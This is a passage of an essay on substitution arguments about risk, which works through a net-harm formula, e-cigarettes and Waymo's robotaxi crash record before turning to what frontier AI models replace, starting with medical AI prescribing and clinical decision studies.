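# Self-driving cars replace human drivers: what do frontier AI models replace?

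## What is a substitution argument about risk?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by a computer instead of a person. Suppose one carries a passenger across a city, and a human driver would otherwise have carried the same passenger along the same route at the same time. Either driver might crash, so the city takes on the robotaxi's crash risk but no longer has the human driver's. The city is safer if the robotaxi's risk is smaller.

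A substitution argument is the claim that a risky new activity is acceptable because it replaces a more dangerous one. People make this argument for nuclear power that replaces coal, and for e-cigarettes that replace cigarettes. It needs a baseline, which is the situation to which one compares the new risk (for self-driving cars, a human driver making the trip). It also needs an estimate of the net risk change, which is the harm the new activity adds minus the harm it removes, over the same period and for a stated group of people. The car industry usually calls a good result a "positive risk balance". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, define this as a computer driver being no less safe than a human one, and trace the idea to a German government ethics commission of 2017.

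The same reasoning could in principle apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The gravest worry about them is catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills very many people or permanently damages civilisation. This includes existential risk, the chance of an event that ends humanity or its prospects. It is much less obvious that frontier models have a large existing harm to displace, as robotaxis do.

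### The arithmetic

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five technical meanings of "risk", two of which matter here. One is the probability of an unwanted event, which is what "catastrophic risk" normally means. The other is the statistical expectation value, roughly the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, such as expected deaths per mile.

Say the new activity amounts to M units (robotaxi miles, for instance) and does harm at a rate r_new per unit. It adds M × r_new of harm. Each new unit also removes D units of the old activity, so M × D old units disappear and take M × D × r_old of harm with them. Subtracting gives:

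net change in harm = M × (r_new − D × r_old)

D is the displacement rate, the amount of the old activity that disappears for each unit of the new one. The result is negative, meaning less harm overall, only if D exceeds r_new / r_old.

Koopman and Widen put US road deaths at about one per 74 million miles, or 13.5 per billion. Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi kills 6 people per billion miles. If a billion robotaxi miles replace a billion human-driven miles, 7.5 fewer people die. The break-even displacement rate is 6 / 13.5, so total deaths fall only if each robotaxi mile replaces more than about 0.44 human-driven miles. If each replaces only 0.3, a billion robotaxi miles cause 6 deaths and prevent 4.05, so about two more people die than before, even though the robotaxi's death rate per mile is less than half the human rate.

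D can fall below 1 because some riders would otherwise have walked or stayed at home, and because a taxi drives empty between fares. Lower prices can also reduce D. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns that cheaper miles are likely to increase demand for travel, which could raise total deaths even if the vehicles are moderately safer than human drivers. Riders who switch from buses remove less harm than those who switch from cars, because a bus is safer per passenger-mile. When the new activity replaces several old ones, one multiplies each displacement rate by its own harm rate and adds the results. If it replaces none, D is zero and all of M × r_new is new harm.

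The harm rate r_old is also harder to determine than it seems. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new robotaxi that has every safety feature and drives in fair weather on empty city streets with the average human driver, who drives a twelve-year-old car, sometimes in snow and sometimes drunk. Most of the difference in harm could come from the car and the weather. Road type also matters. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the state's turnpike.

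The same care applies to dangerous work. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, discusses workers who get hurt cleaning up toxic waste sites. Wiener points out that these workers would otherwise have held jobs with risks of their own, so only the difference in injury rates should count against the cleanup.

### Acceptable compared with what?

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, centres on the idea that deciding whether a risk is acceptable means choosing among options. Strictly, people accept options rather than risks. They weigh an option's risks along with its costs and benefits, and which option is best depends on what else is available. A risk that is reasonable to take when the alternative is worse can be foolish when there is a better option. On this view, no level of risk is low enough to be acceptable in every situation.

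The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, describes the sheer size fallacy: X is accepted; Y is a smaller risk than X; therefore Y should be accepted. One of his examples is telling people to accept a chemical exposure because lightning is more likely to kill them. This reasoning fails because the lightning deaths happen whether or not the chemical is allowed. A comparison can guide a decision directly only when the things compared are alternatives in that decision. For a pesticide, the alternatives are other pesticides or ways of farming without one.

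In terms of the formula, the sheer size fallacy compares r_new with r_old and forgets D. A robotaxi company that defended its crashes by pointing to deaths in swimming pools would commit it. Pointing to human drivers is different, provided the robotaxi really does take their trips. (The climate scientist Judith Curry, who reprinted much of the essay, adds a fair warning: Curry (2013), in *Fallacies of risk*, observes that these fallacies cut both ways, so each side of a dispute can accuse the other of some of them.)

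Even a real alternative may not be the best one available. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer fits its cars with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then adds a self-driving feature that causes some. These cars are still safer than the average car on the road, because most cars lack the braking system. But the safest choice would have been the new car with automatic braking on and the self-driving feature off. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of one driver-supervised feature had an estimated 11% higher crash rate with it on than with it off, after adjustment, while the makers could still claim better safety than the national fleet. A substitution argument that compares the new thing only with the old thing can leave out an option like this, so it should list every realistic option before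 subtracting one risk from another.

### Who bears which harm

The formula adds up harm as if it were all of one kind. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) provided the standard vocabulary for cases where it isn't. They call the risk someone is trying to reduce the "target risk" and the risks created by that attempt "countervailing risks". They classify countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same type as the original and whether it falls on the same people. Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?* reviews the book and several of its cases, and Sovacool's *The low‐carbon risk society* (2024) applies the scheme to 75 published examples. The chlorine case below is from *Risk vs. Risk*, and the others are from Sovacool.

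| Kind of trade-off | Harm | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A ban on a cancer-causing fungicide lets fungi spread other carcinogens in the same food |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in tap water lowers cancer risk and raises the risk of water-borne disease |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A factory cuts toxic air emissions but sends hazardous waste to a landfill, near other people |
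| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Closing the factory protects its neighbours' air and costs its workers their jobs |

"Risk substitution" in this scheme is narrower than a substitution argument, which can involve any of the scheme's four categories. Graham and Wiener mostly studied safety measures with harmful side effects, whereas people usually make a substitution argument to defend something they want for reasons other than safety, such as a cheap ride, by pointing to a helpful side effect.

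Airbags show why the sorting matters. Wiener quotes US government figures from 1997 showing that, since the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both saved more people than they killed, by about 79 to 1 on the driver's side and 5 to 1 on the passenger's side. But driver-side airbags saved and killed the same sort of person, while passenger-side airbags saved adults at the expense of children, which few parents would regard as a simple net benefit. This tradeoff was also avoidable. Wiener (2020) recounts in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that moving children to the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the occupant reduced both risks together.

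Some researchers distrust this kind of analysis. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) summarises a dispute in which Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues argued that many of the well-known trade-offs lacked evidence. One was the claim that a ban on asbestos brake linings would put worse brakes on the road and kill motorists. Graham and Wiener replied that their critics had ignored the longer discussion in their book and in a federal court ruling on the ban. But Wiener had himself written in 1998 that some claimed trade-offs were "no doubt exaggerated" and that each needed empirical study, which concedes much of the critics' point.

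Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore objected that people who look for the hidden harms of regulation tend to leave out its hidden benefits. Lofstedt and Schlag find some truth in that, though they note that the leading proponents do call for counting both. Substitution arguments are prone to the opposite bias, because whoever sells the new activity has an incentive to overstate the harm it removes.

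### Five conditions for a strong argument

Put the formula together with the points about alternatives and victims, and five conditions come out.

1. There is an identifiable old activity. Somebody has to be able to name what stops when the new thing starts. Otherwise there is no r_old to measure, and the comparison drifts back toward lightning.

2. The new activity actually displaces the old one, by more than r_new / r_old. This takes evidence about behaviour. Esty describes Graham's study of US fuel-economy rules, which were meant to save petrol. Efficient cars cost less to run, so people drove more, and because the rules covered only new cars and made them dearer, owners had a reason to hold on to their old, thirsty ones.

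3. Both activities share a unit of exposure. Miles work well for two kinds of car. The choice of unit can still change the verdict: a fleet can lower deaths per mile while raising deaths per head of population, if people travel enough extra miles, and Koopman thinks deaths per head are ultimately the better measure.

4. The harms and the victims are comparable. A risk offset passes easily. In the other three kinds of trade-off somebody has to decide how much one harm, or one person's harm, weighs against another. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's case of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians: 900 lives saved on net, and quite possibly unacceptable. Professions disagree here. Conventional risk analysis sums benefits and risks across everybody, while the ethics of clinical trials demands that the risk to each participant be outweighed by benefits for that same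 participant.

5. Errors are small enough to observe and correct. Before launch, r_new and D are forecasts, and some forecasts will be wrong. After the mad cow disease scandal, as Lofstedt and Schlag relate, regulators in England made surgeons switch to single-use instruments for removing tonsils, for fear that reusable ones would spread the human form of the disease. Several hundred patients suffered excess bleeding and one died. The regulators saw this and reversed the rule in less than a year.

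That last condition gets harder to meet as mistakes grow and become more closely linked. Koopman and Widen point out that a fleet with the same computer driver in every car can fail all at once, for example after a bad software update, while thousands of separate human drivers are unlikely to. The company can then take its cars off the road, but Wiener argues that after an existential catastrophe there may be no chance to correct the mistake. He considers existential risks the strongest case for precaution because they are too rare to provide experience and too destructive to wait for it. Wiener adds that precautions against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another, so even these cases require comparing risks.

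An argument that misses a condition can still have a true conclusion, but it then relies on somebody's judgement where it would otherwise rely on measurement.

### A test case: e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes are a useful test case because US law contains something close to the formula. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a new tobacco product only if selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must judge this for the whole population, considering both how likely existing tobacco users are to stop and how likely non-users are to start. Smokers who switch to e-cigarettes raise D, while non-users who start raise M without displacing anything.

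Suppose a year of vaping does a twentieth of the harm of a year of smoking, which is roughly what Public Health England estimated in 2015, though critics thought the estimate far too confident. If the harm rates are 1 and 20, the break-even displacement rate is 0.05, so vaping reduces total harm if more than one vaper in twenty is a smoker who has switched from cigarettes. Suppose that among 100 vapers, 30 have switched, 40 still smoke as much as before, and 30 never smoked. D is then 0.3 and the net change is 100 × (1 − 6), a fall of 500 units of harm. If ten of those who never smoked later take up cigarettes because of vaping, D falls to 0.2 and the reduction is only 300 units. If vaping also turns out to be half as harmful as smoking, the break-even rate rises to 0.5 and, with D still at 0.2, total harm increases by 600 units. The result therefore depends heavily on r_new, which is the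 number researchers know least well.

The case fits the first few of the five conditions fairly well. Smoking cigarettes is clearly the old activity, at least for smokers, and a person-year of use is a workable common unit. Displacement occurs for some users but not others, which is why the statute requires the FDA to consider both. The case fits less well when it comes to the victims. Nicotine dependence and lung damage are broadly the same sort of harm on either side, but the gain goes largely to adults who already smoke, while much of the loss falls on teenagers who might otherwise never have used nicotine. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is a risk transfer, and a large total gain doesn't settle whether it is fair to the teenagers.

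Correction is possible but slow. Surveys can show within about a year who has started vaping, and the FDA can withdraw an authorisation. But cancers take decades to appear, so a serious mistake about r_new could hurt a great many people before anyone was sure of it. Regulators and doctors would still be there to find the mistake and pull the products from sale.

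## How much risk does a robotaxi remove when it replaces a human driver?

The harm from robotaxis is easier to measure than the harm from e-cigarettes, because a crash does its damage at once and US regulators make the companies report it. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. The only company that publishes that number is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and dominates the US robotaxi business. So almost everything known about r_new, the harm a robotaxi does per mile, comes from Waymo's cars, and other companies' cars could be much safer or much more dangerous.

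### Waymo's record

Waymo's (2026) latest figures, released on 24 September, run to the end of June 2026. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

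| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and in about 180 injury crashes where it predicts just over 1,000. These counts include every crash in which something touched a moving Waymo, whoever caused it. The biggest reduction was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half, which makes sense because a car can't do much to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

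Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense neighbourhoods have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so it weights each small area by how many miles its own cars drive there. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because a federal study found that drivers fail to report about 32% of these to the police. It makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

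The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but if the benchmark counted crashes, the robotaxi's crash rate would look twice as high as theirs.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate for injury crashes drops from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. An outside study shows that weighting by location matters more than this correction, at least in San Francisco.

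Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked Waymo's record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. They dealt with the reporting problem differently, by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Most were too trivial to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers on similar roads in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

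In San Francisco, though, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the gap comes from counting different kinds of crash. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues used the human crash rate for the whole urban area and did not weight it towards the crowded streets where Waymo does much of its driving. San Francisco has the lowest human crash rate of the four cities in their study, but the highest of the five in Waymo's data. Weighting the benchmark by location, as Waymo does, seems right in principle, because a car that drives downtown should be compared with people who drive there. But it makes the size of the San Francisco gain depend heavily on a model of the human crash rate.

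### Is the average driver the right comparison?

A robotaxi passenger in a big city might otherwise have taken an Uber, whose driver may be better than the average motorist. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, by the New York advocacy group Open Plans and researchers at Hunter College, argues that regulators should compare robotaxis with these professional drivers. It estimates that the city's for-hire drivers are about 14 times safer than its average driver, according to Long Branch Mike's *Robotaxi NYC safety case doesn't hold up*. It also found that Waymo's national rate of serious and fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

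That second claim rests on very small numbers. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes points out that a third of the evidence is a single crash, in which a human driver in a Tesla hit a line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour and killed someone. One of the struck cars then bumped a Waymo. The claim also compares driving in two quite different groups of cities. Waymo replies that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide enough range of crashes to build a benchmark.

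Still, the critics are right to ask which driver a robotaxi replaces, because r_old in the formula for net risk is the crash rate of whoever would have done the driving. If New York's 14-to-1 ratio held for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, professional drivers there would have about 0.27 injury crashes per million miles, and a Waymo, at 0.67, would be more dangerous than the professional driver it replaced. Nobody has shown that the ratio applies there. The comparison can also favour Waymo, because a robotaxi that takes someone home from a bar at 2 a.m. may replace a drunk driver, who is far more dangerous than average.

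Newer cars appear to explain only a small part of Waymo's safety gain. Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, so some of the gain could come from better brakes and bodywork. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers as a whole, and 90% lower than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

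The results are limited to the kinds of roads Waymo has driven on. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports the view of Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, that Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that it wasn't fair to compare this with human driving in general. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers. But Waymo has only recently begun carrying passengers on freeways and hasn't yet driven enough miles there to report a rate. Its cities also get little snow, and Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are yearly averages.

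Liu also complained that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis, and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo disputes this because it files its crash reports with the government and lets anyone download the figures and redo the calculations. Teoh and colleagues have since counted the crashes themselves from the government's files and reached a similar answer, which removes much of the worry, although they still had to take the mileage from Waymo.

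Another complaint concerns the remote workers whom the cars can contact in confusing situations. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that no safety claim is complete without an account of what these people do. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Whether software or a remote helper prevents a crash makes little difference to net risk, as long as the company keeps enough helpers as its fleet grows, which isn't guaranteed. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections, and Cummings suspects that the remote operation played a part.

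Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers their injury count however well they drive. Of the 64 crashed Waymos that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo answers convincingly that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

All these figures describe cars whose software keeps changing. Philip Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major changes because a bad update could be dangerous. Waymo says it tests every major update on roads and in simulation before release. Its record across several years, cities and versions is decent evidence that this testing works, but in December 2025 it had to recall its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses.

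### What the record can't yet tell about deaths

Nobody knows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Zipper reports that over about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, including the 98-mile-an-hour pile-up, and were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, calculates that this is about one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of about one per 80 million.

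Two deaths are too few to support any conclusion, however. At the average American rate, 127 million miles of driving would result in 1.6 deaths on average, and in two or more nearly half the time. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would still have two or more deaths over that distance about one time in five.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, anticipated this problem in *Driving to safety* (2016), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability as measured by deaths and injuries. Driving that far would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or even centuries.

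Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a lot of driving to show that robotaxis cause fewer of them. If human drivers kill someone every 80 million miles on average, the chance that they would go 240 million miles without a death is e⁻³, or about 5%. A robotaxi fleet must therefore drive about 240 million miles without a death before we can be 95% confident that it is safer. Each death increases the distance required, and a fleet that is only 20% safer than human drivers needs several billion miles to show it.

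Koopman thinks about 2 billion miles would be enough for a clear comparison in Waymo's case. In June 2026 Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week. At that rate it would reach 2 billion in a little over eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees that the mileage is too low for conclusions about deaths alone. For now the company relies on indirect evidence. Serious crashes, which usually show up in safety records before deaths do, have fallen steeply. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are good signs, but Waymo ran the simulations on its own product.

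Kalra and Paddock were right that no company could prove its cars safe before putting them on the road. Waymo has now driven enough miles to assess the risk of injury, but it did so with paying passengers on board and around pedestrians who had not agreed to take part in a test. That was tolerable because the mistakes were small enough to survive and correct.

### Does a robotaxi mile remove a human-driven mile?

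Whether these low rates per mile make a city safer depends on D, the number of human-driven miles that each robotaxi mile removes. D depends on how far the robotaxi drives empty and on what its passengers would otherwise have done.

Empty miles are the better-measured part. California makes robotaxi companies report how far their cars drive while waiting for a request, on the way to a pick-up, and with a passenger on board. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026), an MIT study, covers 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Waymo's cars had a passenger for 54% of those miles. The figure was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew, and has stayed at 55–57% since the middle of 2025, so about 44% of the miles are now empty. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* (2026) that this is partly because robotaxis have to spread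 out from a depot, while Uber drivers set out from homes all over the city.

The empty miles lower D, which partly supports Zipper's point in the same article that they seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. But they don't make r_new any worse than it looks, because Waymo's crash rate already includes crashes on empty miles.

If every passenger would otherwise have driven a car on the same route, 100 Waymo miles replace about 56 human-driven miles, so D is 0.56. If the passengers would have taken an Uber instead, D is higher, because the Uber would also have driven some miles empty. Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) reports that the Hunter College researchers found that a Waymo in California drives 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, against 0.49 for ride-hail cars in New York. At those rates, a Waymo drives 1.71 miles in total for each passenger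 mile and an Uber drives 1.49, which makes D about 0.87.

D might be lower in New York itself, because Waymo's cars in California spend much of their empty time parked and a robotaxi in Manhattan would have trouble finding a space. Waymo says its empty mileage is falling. The company also has a financial motive to reduce that mileage, since it owns the cars and pays for every mile.

It's hard to know how many passengers take robotaxi rides that replace no driving, or how many will once rides get cheaper. Stephen Mattingly and Farah Naz of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 25 earlier studies of how self-driving cars would affect total travel. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) reports their result as an average increase of about 6% (5.3% if people share the cars and 6.9% if they own them).

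Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that these studies are mostly simulations and that few use data on real passengers. Many assume that people find time in a self-driving car less of a burden than time at the wheel, which almost guarantees that the models will predict more travel. Riggs prefers data from Waymo's cars, and notes that the empty share of their mileage fell from about 63% to 44%.

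Riggs is right about the simulations, but the Waymo data cannot determine D either. Mileage logs record whether someone was in the car, not whether that person would otherwise have taken the bus. To measure D properly, researchers would have to ask passengers how they would have travelled without the robotaxi, or compare total traffic in similar cities with and without robotaxis.

If self-driving cars took over all driving, total mileage rose by 6%, and Waymo's injury rate held everywhere, injury crashes would still fall by about 81%. Extra travel matters much more when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer but increase driving by 30% raise total crashes by 4%.

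### Where the gain runs out

The break-even displacement rate for injury crashes is 0.67 / 3.77, or about 0.18, so Waymo reduces these crashes if 100 Waymo miles remove more than 18 average human-driven miles. The table illustrates this with made-up mixes of passengers and counts trips on public transport as harmless.

| What passengers would have done | D | Injury crashes removed per million Waymo miles | Injury crashes added | Net change |
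|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human-driven mile for every Waymo mile | 1 | 3.77 | 0.67 | −3.10 |
| All would have taken ride-hail, with average drivers | 0.87 | 3.28 | 0.67 | −2.61 |
| All would have taken ride-hail, with drivers who crash half as often | 0.87 | 1.64 | 0.67 | −0.97 |
| All would have driven themselves | 0.56 | 2.11 | 0.67 | −1.44 |
| A quarter would have driven, three quarters would have taken public transport | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.67 | +0.14 |

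The top row shows the comparison Waymo uses when it reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If its passengers would all have driven themselves, Waymo prevented closer to 390. That is still a large reduction, even after accounting for the miles the cars drive empty.

The bottom row shows no gain. With 44% of miles empty, the gain disappears once about 68% of passenger miles come from people who would not have gone by car. That share seems high for Phoenix, where most people drive everywhere. It is more plausible in Manhattan, especially if robotaxi fares fell to the price of a subway ticket. Teoh and colleagues similarly warn that the benefit of exposing fewer people to injury could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add to traffic.

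The answer also depends on which harm we count. For serious crashes, the break-even rate is only about 0.05 because Waymo's advantage is so large. Even in the bottom row, where D is 0.14, there would be fewer serious injuries and slightly more minor ones, a tradeoff most people would accept.

Waymo says its cars would cause a net rise in crashes only if total driving increased by more than 80%, which it calls unrealistic. This is slightly wrong, because the threshold applies to Waymo's own miles rather than to all driving. Injury crashes go up if more than 82 of every 100 Waymo miles are a net addition to traffic. That is unlikely at present, but far more plausible than an 80% rise in total driving, which Waymo could never cause because it drives a tiny fraction of the miles in any city.

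### What waiting costs

If robotaxis do prevent crashes, keeping them off the road means more deaths, and people make the same point about delaying AI. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, modelled different rules for when to allow self-driving cars. According to the summary in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), allowing the cars once they are somewhat safer than human drivers saves more lives over thirty years than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

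About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers replaced them mile for mile in a quarter of all driving, they would save about 1,000 lives a year. Waiting ten years for something better would mean about 10,000 more deaths. The early cars would improve in the meantime, so the people who waited might not end up with a better car than the people who didn't.

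This generously assumes that the cars in the model are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, and that someone knows they are. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock shows that road tests can't establish that the cars cause fewer deaths until they have driven an enormous distance. A rule to launch as soon as the cars are slightly safer is therefore hard to follow, because slight improvements take the longest to detect.

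An early launch can also set the technology back if it goes wrong. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another driver's car had knocked her into its path. Regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors shut the company down the following year. If a premature launch delays the technology by several years, the calculation should also include the lives lost because of that delay.

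The benefit also depends on displacement (D), the number of human-driven miles that each robotaxi mile replaces. A car that is 10% safer per mile than a human driver reduces harm only if D is above 0.9. A taxi fleet that drives 44% of its miles empty can't reach that by replacing private cars, because D is at most 0.56 even if every passenger would otherwise have driven. Its cars have to be at least 44% safer than the drivers they replace to avoid increasing harm. "Slightly safer than a human" is therefore too low a standard for a robotaxi, though it may be reasonable for a privately owned car that drives itself to work and stays there.

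Families for Safe Streets, an American group of people hurt or bereaved in crashes, wants a much higher standard. In June 2026 it proposed that self-driving cars should be ten times safer than human drivers on average before full commercial use, and no worse than human drivers in any of the conditions where they operate. Cars that were two or four times safer could run in supervised pilot projects, which is meant to limit the harm caused by waiting. Changing Lanes, whose author advised on the proposal, says Waymo already meets the tenfold standard. Waymo far exceeds it for serious crashes, but its injury crashes are only about 5.6 times rarer than the human benchmark, and the proposal demands a tenfold reduction in those as well. If applied strictly, the rule would therefore keep Waymo, the safest robotaxi fleet measured so far, out of full commercial use.

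Zipper lists ways to prevent crashes that cost less than robotaxis, such as devices that stop drivers from speeding, smaller cars, traffic cameras, protected bike lanes and better buses. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has any robotaxis. Waymo answers that cities can do all of this and have robotaxis too, since private investors pay for the cars. That is a good reply as long as politicians don't use the promise of robotaxis as a reason to delay these measures.

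## What does a frontier model replace?

A robotaxi does one job, which a human driver used to do. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments, so it is much harder to say what it replaces. It might replace human work, the search engines and textbooks that already help people do dangerous things, or the fallible people who run power stations and nuclear forces. Or it might replace nothing and add a new hazard to the existing ones.

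### Human work on particular tasks

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI prescribe acne treatments to people who had not seen a doctor. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how it works. The system, made by Nolla Health, uses photos of the patient's face and structured medical information to pick from a list of preapproved treatments. It can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample once a week.

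This meets most of the five conditions for a strong substitution argument about as well as robotaxis do. The old activity is a doctor prescribing for acne, and the natural unit is one prescription. The AI's mistakes harm the same patient the doctor's would have. A wrong acne cream is far more likely to cause a rash than a death, so the doctors can find mistakes and correct them. But the numbers are small. A system that gave 3% of patients a bad prescription would still have about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show who was right in the other cases or how often two doctors would agree.

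The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest on whether the app replaces anyone. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI will matter most when it gets care to people who would otherwise go without. If the app does that, it isn't replacing a doctor for those patients. Treating their acne benefits them, but that is a different benefit from doing a doctor's work with fewer mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do such work with fewer mistakes. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025) reviewed 461 past visits to an online urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, an American hospital group. The patients were adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. An AI questioned each patient by chat and suggested a diagnosis and treatment, then a physician made the final decision. The study rated the AI's advice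 as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%, according to the summary in epocrates' *AI excels in virtual urgent care decision support* (2025). The two scored equally in about 68% of visits, while the AI scored higher in about 21% and the physician in about 11%.

The study included only visits where the AI was confident enough to give advice, which biases the results in its favor. The physicians could also see the AI's suggestions, though nobody knows whether they looked. If they followed some of them, the true gap between the AI and an unaided physician could be larger. The physicians were better than the AI at adapting to new information during the consultation.

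*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) looked at more serious mistakes. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm in 100 real cases where a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Following an AI's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In most of the severe errors, the AI left out something the patient needed. In a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, those who could use AI did better than those restricted to conventional resources, but leading models working alone did better still.

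Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. That is the right baseline for a patient who has no doctor, and even the worst AI system beats it. It's probably a bad baseline for mild acne, though, because a doctor was worried enough about each of these cases to consult a specialist.

An AI can perform well on average and still make dangerous mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that almost all of an AI's responses in African primary care clinics followed local guidelines, yet 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice, and clinicians fully or partly adopted that advice in 67 of 115 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that later checks found no patient who was harmed as a result, but argues from that study and other evidence that AI isn't ready to make clinical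 decisions by itself. That seems right for medicine as a whole, but we can't tell from the 7.8% whether the AI is worse than the clinicians without knowing how often they give harmful advice on their own. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians on decisions about how much care a patient needs. Most models matched physicians on ordinary cases, but they were more likely to recommend care that the patient didn't need.

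A model can replace human work on a particular task and reduce harm if the model is good and the task suits it.

### Why a safe task does not make a safe model

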